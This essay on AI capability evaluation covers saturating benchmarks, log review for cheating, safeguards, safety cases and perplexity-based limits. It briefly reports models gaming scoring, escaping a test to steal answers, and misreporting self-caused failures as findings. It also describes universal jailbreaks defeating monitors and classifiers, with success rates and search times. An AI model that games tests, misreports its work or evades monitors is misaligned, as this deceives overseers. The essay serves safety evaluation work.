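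*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round of the study, in which Epoch gave each model 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and planning research. Each model received about as much background information as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task with no human help. Its score is the percentage of items it satisfied on the checklist Epoch would use for a person's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that work scoring 65% would still go back for revision, and that the model may have satisfied mainly the easier items.

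The previous versions of the two models had tied at 65% in that October round. If the tasks and marking stayed the same, Anthropic's model improved greatly in a month and OpenAI's did not, but the index did not show this difference. The 17-point gap is a rough estimate, though. If the gap typically varied by 25 points from task to task, a test of 11 tasks would have a margin of error of about 17 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 34 points.

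Even an accurate index could also hide the difference between models, because models with different strengths can reach the same total. Before the 5.2 and 6.2 versions, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. An employer who chose a model for programming by the total alone would have picked the wrong one.

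Other tests based on professional work give different results. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and hacking, though they considered it bad at software engineering. The Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, is stricter than Epoch's partial marks, because a project counts only if people judge the result at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Since there is no single level of real-world performance to check a benchmark against, evaluators should choose work that resembles the threat model.

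A developer could check a biology test by using a harmless project that needs similar skills, as Anthropic did when it asked teams to protect a crop from an engineered disease.

Tasks taken from real work can also become too easy for models. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them such a small token budget that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Human evaluators can make the same mistake, and reading the logs is the easiest way to catch it.

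### Combining the signs

Each sign suggests a particular fault, but each can also be a false alarm:

| Sign | Likely fault | How a false alarm arises | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log shows the model finding the answer or changing the marking | The score is too high | The rules allowed the shortcut, or it did not help | Close the shortcut and repeat the task |
| The strongest models all fail the same tasks | The tasks are broken and the score is too low | The tasks are hard but fair | Have an expert solve them |
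| The model gives up without making a clear mistake | A hidden refusal lowered the score | The model was really stuck | Repeat the task with a version that does not refuse |
| Evaluators cannot recover an ability that someone has hidden | Elicitation is too weak | The artificial lock is unusually strong | Try other locks and more training |
| Models have similar scores, but one has much better transcripts | The test is too easy | The judge prefers that model's style | Give both models harder tasks |
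| Models have similar scores but differ in real work | The test misses an important ability | The work sample is small or needs other skills | Add tasks closer to the threat model |

Evaluators should start with the logs, because an incorrect score would distort all the later comparisons. A language model can review the logs first, and people can check the ones it flags. Suppose the model being tested cheated in 10 of 1,000 attempts, and the reviewing model flags nine of those and 5% of the honest attempts. It will flag about 59 logs, of which only nine show cheating. People can easily read 59 logs, but a developer who reported that total without checking it would make cheating look about six times as common as it was. People should also read a random sample of the unflagged logs to estimate how much cheating the reviewing model missed.

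The next step is to check whether the doubtful cases could change the conclusion. Suppose a developer will rule out a capability only if a model passes no more than 20 of 50 tasks, a limit that already allows for chance. The model passes 15, but the logs show that it refused four others without saying so and that its tools failed on five more. Counting all nine as passes would give 24, so the developer cannot yet rule out the capability. It repairs the tools and repeats the nine tasks with a version of the model that does not refuse. That version passes three, which brings the total to 18, within the limit. A pass that may have involved cheating should still count as a pass until the developer has repeated the task without the shortcut. A developer who wants to show that a model has improved should instead count every doubtful pass as a failure.

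If the corrected score is still reassuring, evaluators should check their elicitation methods on a model known to have a hidden ability. They can then compare models' transcripts and performance on real work to see whether the test is missing differences between them.

When the signs conflict, evaluators should first check whether they concern the same ability. Epoch and GDPx rank the models differently, but they use different tasks, so both rankings can be correct. A developer worried about hacking should give more weight to the hacking results than to either average.

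If the signs concern the same ability, a confirmed success should outweigh a low estimate, because the success shows what the model can do. Suppose a model scores poorly on a hacking test and its transcripts look unimpressive, but it breaks into a realistic practice network without help. The developer should conclude that the test or the elicitation understated the model's ability. If the model does well on the test but fails on the practice network, the developer should check whether missing tools, refusals or time limits caused the failure before treating it as reassuring.

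A developer who reversed a decision at every warning would rarely clear any model. Five independent checks that each give a false alarm 5% of the time will produce at least one false alarm about 23% of the time. The developer should therefore decide in advance which signs will reopen a decision, and confirm them by repeating the test or using a second method. If the signs still conflict with the scores, the developer should not claim to have ruled out the dangerous capability.

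These rules need one exception for models with a new training method or a new way of working. Evaluators should disregard a low estimate from such a model's transcripts until they have measured several others like it on harder tasks.

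## What can support a safety claim once the old tests have run out?

When tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, a developer still has to decide whether to release the model. The developer can build harder tests, or rely on expert judgement and uplift trials. It can assume the model has the ability and depend on safeguards to prevent misuse. It can also slow development until measurement improves.

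Harder tests and expert judgement may still show that a model lacks the ability. Safeguards support a different claim, that the ability will do little harm. Slowing down supports neither claim by itself, but it gives developers time to gather evidence.

### Harder tests and expert judgement

With a harder test, the safety claim still rests on what a model did or failed to do, which outsiders can check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for example, describes four attack scenarios that OpenAI added to its cyber range for this programming model. Two earlier models failed all four, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved two. The new scenarios separated the models well, but by the time OpenAI published the results, half of them could no longer serve as evidence of safety.

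Evaluators can also change the kind of test. When no single step is clearly the main obstacle for an attacker, the Frontier Model Forum suggests simulating a large part of the attack, with and without the model. Evaluators then don't have to guess which step is hardest, and they can use the same simulation to test safeguards.

A harder test can again rule out a dangerous ability only if the model lacks that ability. Every model fails at something, so a developer who keeps raising the difficulty will eventually find a failure to report, but an attacker may not need to do the task that the model failed.

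Expert judgement and uplift trials can cover things that no automatic test covers, such as whether a real person could use the model's advice. But trials are slow and usually small, and opinions are hard for outsiders to check, as Anthropic's staff surveys showed. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was below its threshold for automated research, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". This is candid, but readers can't tell how much further the company's confidence could fall before it changed its conclusion.

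Expert opinion is easier to use as a warning. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic could add safeguards based on that report without knowing exactly how dangerous the model was.

### How the burden of proof changes

A developer that can't show that a model lacks an ability may make a precautionary classification, which means treating the model as over the threshold without proof that it is. The developer then has to show that its safeguards are good enough.

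The chance that a serious attempt at misuse succeeds is roughly the chance that the model is capable enough multiplied by the chance that the attempt gets past the safeguards. If tests leave only a 1% chance that the model is capable enough, the overall chance is at most 1%, even with no safeguards. If the developer has to assume that the model is capable enough, keeping the overall chance to 1% requires safeguards that stop 99% of attempts.

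The best argument for this approach is that the developer no longer has to settle a question it can't answer. It can also test and repair safeguards, and if the model turns out to be harmless, the downside is mostly inconvenience to users. The objection is that tests of safeguards have the same weakness as tests of the model. When testers fail to break a safeguard, a better attacker might still succeed, just as a model that fails a test might succeed with better elicitation.

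### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for known weapons but had improved somewhat on related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections whether or not the model needed them, both to have them ready in time and to gain practice in running them.

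Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tests. Anthropic released the model without having decided whether it was over the threshold, and explained that this takes longer to determine as models get closer. The company said it might return to the older protections if further testing showed they were enough.

Anthropic still relied on ruling out the need for stronger protections in two cases. It concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next tier of protection, ASL-4, and it released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 standard. A developer that places a model in a higher tier as a precaution therefore still has to rule out the tier above, and the tests for that tier can also stop being informative.

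The ASL-3 standard requires protection against persistent attempts at misuse. Experts had told Anthropic that a model would mostly help weapons makers through many exchanges over a long process. The company therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get around a model's safeguards, and did not try to block every isolated fact.

If a filter misses 10% of harmful requests at random, an attacker who needs answers to 20 of them has a negligible chance of getting all 20 through. But a universal jailbreak can make the filter miss all 20, so its 90% success rate on ordinary harmful requests would give little protection.

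Anthropic's main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers, and immediately blocked harmful ones. Slower monitors checked for anything the classifiers had missed, and Anthropic paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks. It aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of each discovery. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

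These defences work only while Anthropic controls the model. The company added more than 100 security measures, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, but its security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or attackers with the skills of a leading state. Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that a developer who publishes a model's weights may be unable to meet the red-teaming requirement, because users could remove the safeguards through further training.

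Anthropic's decision to add protections was sound on the evidence it had, but it's harder to judge whether those protections were sufficient. The standard requires the company to state in advance what evidence would show that risk remains acceptable. Anthropic's table of measures lists monitoring, payments for reported jailbreaks and intelligence about attackers under this requirement, but it gives no figure at which the company would conclude that the protections had failed.

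### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI also prepared early. In the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it predicted that its models would soon reach "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to TechInformed, it was planning as if each new model might reach that level. A model with High capability removes an existing obstacle to large-scale hacking, either by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting important flaws.

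OpenAI used three tests as early warnings. Professional capture-the-flag challenges measured skill at finding and exploiting flaws, CVE-Bench measured consistency on real web applications, and the cyber range measured whole operations. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so failing any one could support ruling that rating out.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI treated it as High, though the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful on social media, where he called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

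The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not been consistent enough for a High rating, but it scored 87% on CVE-Bench, compared with 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that is a difference of about three attempts in 102, which could easily be due to chance. If the threshold was between those scores, chance could also have changed the decision not to rate the older model High. The gap was larger on the cyber range, where the new model solved 12 of 15 scenarios and the old one solved eight.

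Other results were evidence against a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex failed a scenario in which it had to avoid detection, and it solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, the private test with simulated defenders. A developer looking for a reason to rule out the ability could have cited either result. OpenAI instead followed its rule about the three tests, which illustrates why developers should decide such rules in advance.

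OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were sufficient. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, restricted suspicious accounts and asked heavy users of risky functions to verify their identity. On deliberately difficult examples, the main monitor caught 78% of the prompts and 89% of the responses it should have flagged. But most of what it flagged in that set was acceptable, including about three-quarters of the flagged responses. Such false alarms can make reviewers slower to find real attackers.

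Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks that would defeat the monitor and found six complete ones, or about one every 230 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about 10 hours. That jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests when allowed up to 200 attempts at each.

OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because jailbreaks are hard to find, it can fix them quickly, and attackers who find one may still lose their accounts. The threat of losing an account is the strongest reason, since someone who needs hundreds of attempts gives the monitor many chances to detect the attack. The Institute's result considerably weakens the claim that jailbreaks are hard to find. An average over all testers is also the wrong measure of difficulty, because the most skilled attackers matter most.

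The safeguards were also designed mainly to stop outsiders from misusing the model. OpenAI monitored its own staff's use only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a full case about internal risks. It said its framework required internal safeguards only if a model with High hacking ability could also work independently for long periods, but it had no robust test for that. For internal use, OpenAI was therefore still relying partly on the model's inability to work this way, which it could not measure well. Apollo Research, which tested the model for OpenAI, noted that the model's growing skill at sabotage might reduce confidence in safety arguments based on inability.

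### Safety cases that can expire

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in the UK have long had to write them. A developer states the overall claim, divides it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The developer should also list the assumptions behind the case and say what observation would show that one had failed. If that observation were made, the case would no longer be valid, and the developer would have to repair it or restrict the model.

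Anthropic did something similar for Opus 4. It said it would keep reviewing several uncertain points, including how long an attacker would need access to the model, how many potential attackers there are, and how complicated the route to a weapon is.

In an invented example, a developer claims that its model will not give a novice enough help to make a known biological weapon:

| Assumption | Evidence | The case expires if |
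|---|---|---|
| A novice needs four weeks of unrestricted help | Expert interviews and an uplift trial | Novices in a trial succeed with less |
| Finding a universal jailbreak takes about 200 hours | Red-teaming | Anyone finds one in under 100 hours |
| The developer fixes each jailbreak within a week of its first use | Monitoring records | A jailbreak works for longer |
| No attacker has the model's weights | Security audits | Someone steals or publishes them |

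An attacker who works 40 hours a week would spend five weeks finding a jailbreak and then have one week to use it. To get four weeks of help, the attacker would need 24 weeks and four jailbreaks, which would give the developer many chances to notice.

Now another company releases a model that is very good at finding jailbreaks and cuts the search to two hours. The attacker can get the same help in little more than four weeks. The first developer's model has not changed and would score the same on every biology test, but the safety case no longer holds. A developer who reviewed the case only before releasing its own new models would miss this, so it would need to repeat the red-teaming whenever a much stronger model became available to attackers.

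Expiry conditions also make a developer's judgement easier to check. If OpenAI had adopted the 100-hour condition in this example, the Institute's 10-hour jailbreak would probably have triggered it before release. OpenAI could still have argued that its account controls were enough, but it would have had to revise the argument openly.

The main weakness of a safety case is that its author may rely on an assumption without noticing it. An evaluator running a hacking test in early 2026 might have listed many ways the score could be wrong without considering that the model could escape and steal the answers. A neat structure can then give readers too much confidence. Outside reviewers can look for unstated assumptions, and developers can add a condition that any serious incident not covered by the case suspends it until they have explained what happened.

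### Slowing down

The case for slowing development is that every other approach takes time. Experts need months to run a good trial or build a realistic test, and a new model may arrive before they finish. Slower development would give them more time to study existing models.

But a pause helps only if somebody uses it to improve measurement and has decided what would justify continuing. A company that pauses alone may also fall behind less careful competitors. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to harm.

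In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how capable AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The companies would need a measure of capability that the next few models won't outgrow. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one.

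### Perplexity as a limit

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of the ability of modern AI comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He therefore proposes comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well they do this. A model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens, then:

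loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss (lower is better) was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

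This measure avoids several of the faults that make tests uninformative. OpenAI uses private code that it keeps out of training, so models should not have memorised it. A model at this stage has not yet learned to refuse requests. The measure also has no pass mark for scores to bunch around. The loss can never reach zero, however, because some of any text is unpredictable.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would set common limits using loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's loss figures. However, he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

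The most serious problem is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of later training, particularly reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 was more capable.

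Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. During that period, OpenAI deployed its first system with High capability in biology, and an evaluator who watched only the loss would have had little warning of it.

Kaplan also argues that companies could easily cheat. A developer could stay within the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous because flawed training tasks contributed to some of Anthropic's recent incidents.

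Companies' results are also hard to compare. Suppose one model divides a file into 1,000 tokens and has an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 900. Another predicts the same file equally well but divides it into 900 tokens, so its average loss is 1.00 and it looks worse. Companies could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but The Rupture Brief notes that each company also tests on its own private code. Testing every company's model on the same secret text, held by an outside body, would solve more of the problem.

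These objections rule out relying on loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger than loss does, but they are harder to estimate. Anthropic's capability index is already imprecise for its newest models, and its estimates of the research speedup depend partly on surveys.

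Even a perfect measure of loss could not by itself show that a model lacks dangerous abilities, because nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which loss. Companies could still use it as a trigger for testing. They could agree to stop and test thoroughly each time loss fell by a certain amount, without needing to know what they would find. They would need a similar trigger for reinforcement learning, and an outside body would have to check both.

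### Can a law name the tests?

A law that names a particular test holds every developer to the same test, and a company cannot quietly replace it when it dislikes the result. But the law may still require the test after models have become too capable for it to be informative. Akhtar and colleagues consider this most harmful when the test was already a poor measure, because a high score then creates false confidence that the question is settled. They recommend requiring developers to report uncertainty, how close the top scores are to each other, and results for separate skills.

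The EU's AI Act relies partly on a numerical threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The threshold is easy to check, but it has a similar weakness to a limit on loss. Epoch AI points out that the same computing power produces different amounts of capability depending on the kind of training, and that reasoning training probably yields more than other kinds. The European Commission can update the threshold.

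The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more flexible about tests. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art" and for open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected abilities. It lists benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies as examples of evidence but doesn't prescribe a fixed set of tests. Evaluators can therefore replace a test that is no longer informative without waiting for a new code, although officials have to decide what counts as state of the art.

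California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves even more to developers. The largest ones must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how they assess whether a model has reached their thresholds for catastrophic risk. If they change the framework significantly, they must publish their reasons within 30 days. That would help outsiders judge threshold revisions like Anthropic's. But the law doesn't set the thresholds or choose the tests, so a developer could rely on a weak test and still comply if it followed its own published framework.

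US federal agencies had until August 1, 2026, to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, according to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026). Officials could base secret tests on information about real attacks that they would never publish. But models can outgrow secret tests too, and independent researchers would have difficulty noticing. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing the spread of scores and when they retire each test, without revealing the questions.

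A law could also set the burden of proof and leave the choice of tests to evaluators. For example, it could require strong safeguards for every model above a certain level of general capability unless the developer showed that the model lacked the dangerous ability. Developers would file their safety cases, including the expiry conditions, with a regulator and report when one of those conditions occurred. The regulator would still need enough expertise to reject a weak case and the power to restrict a model while the developer repaired the case.
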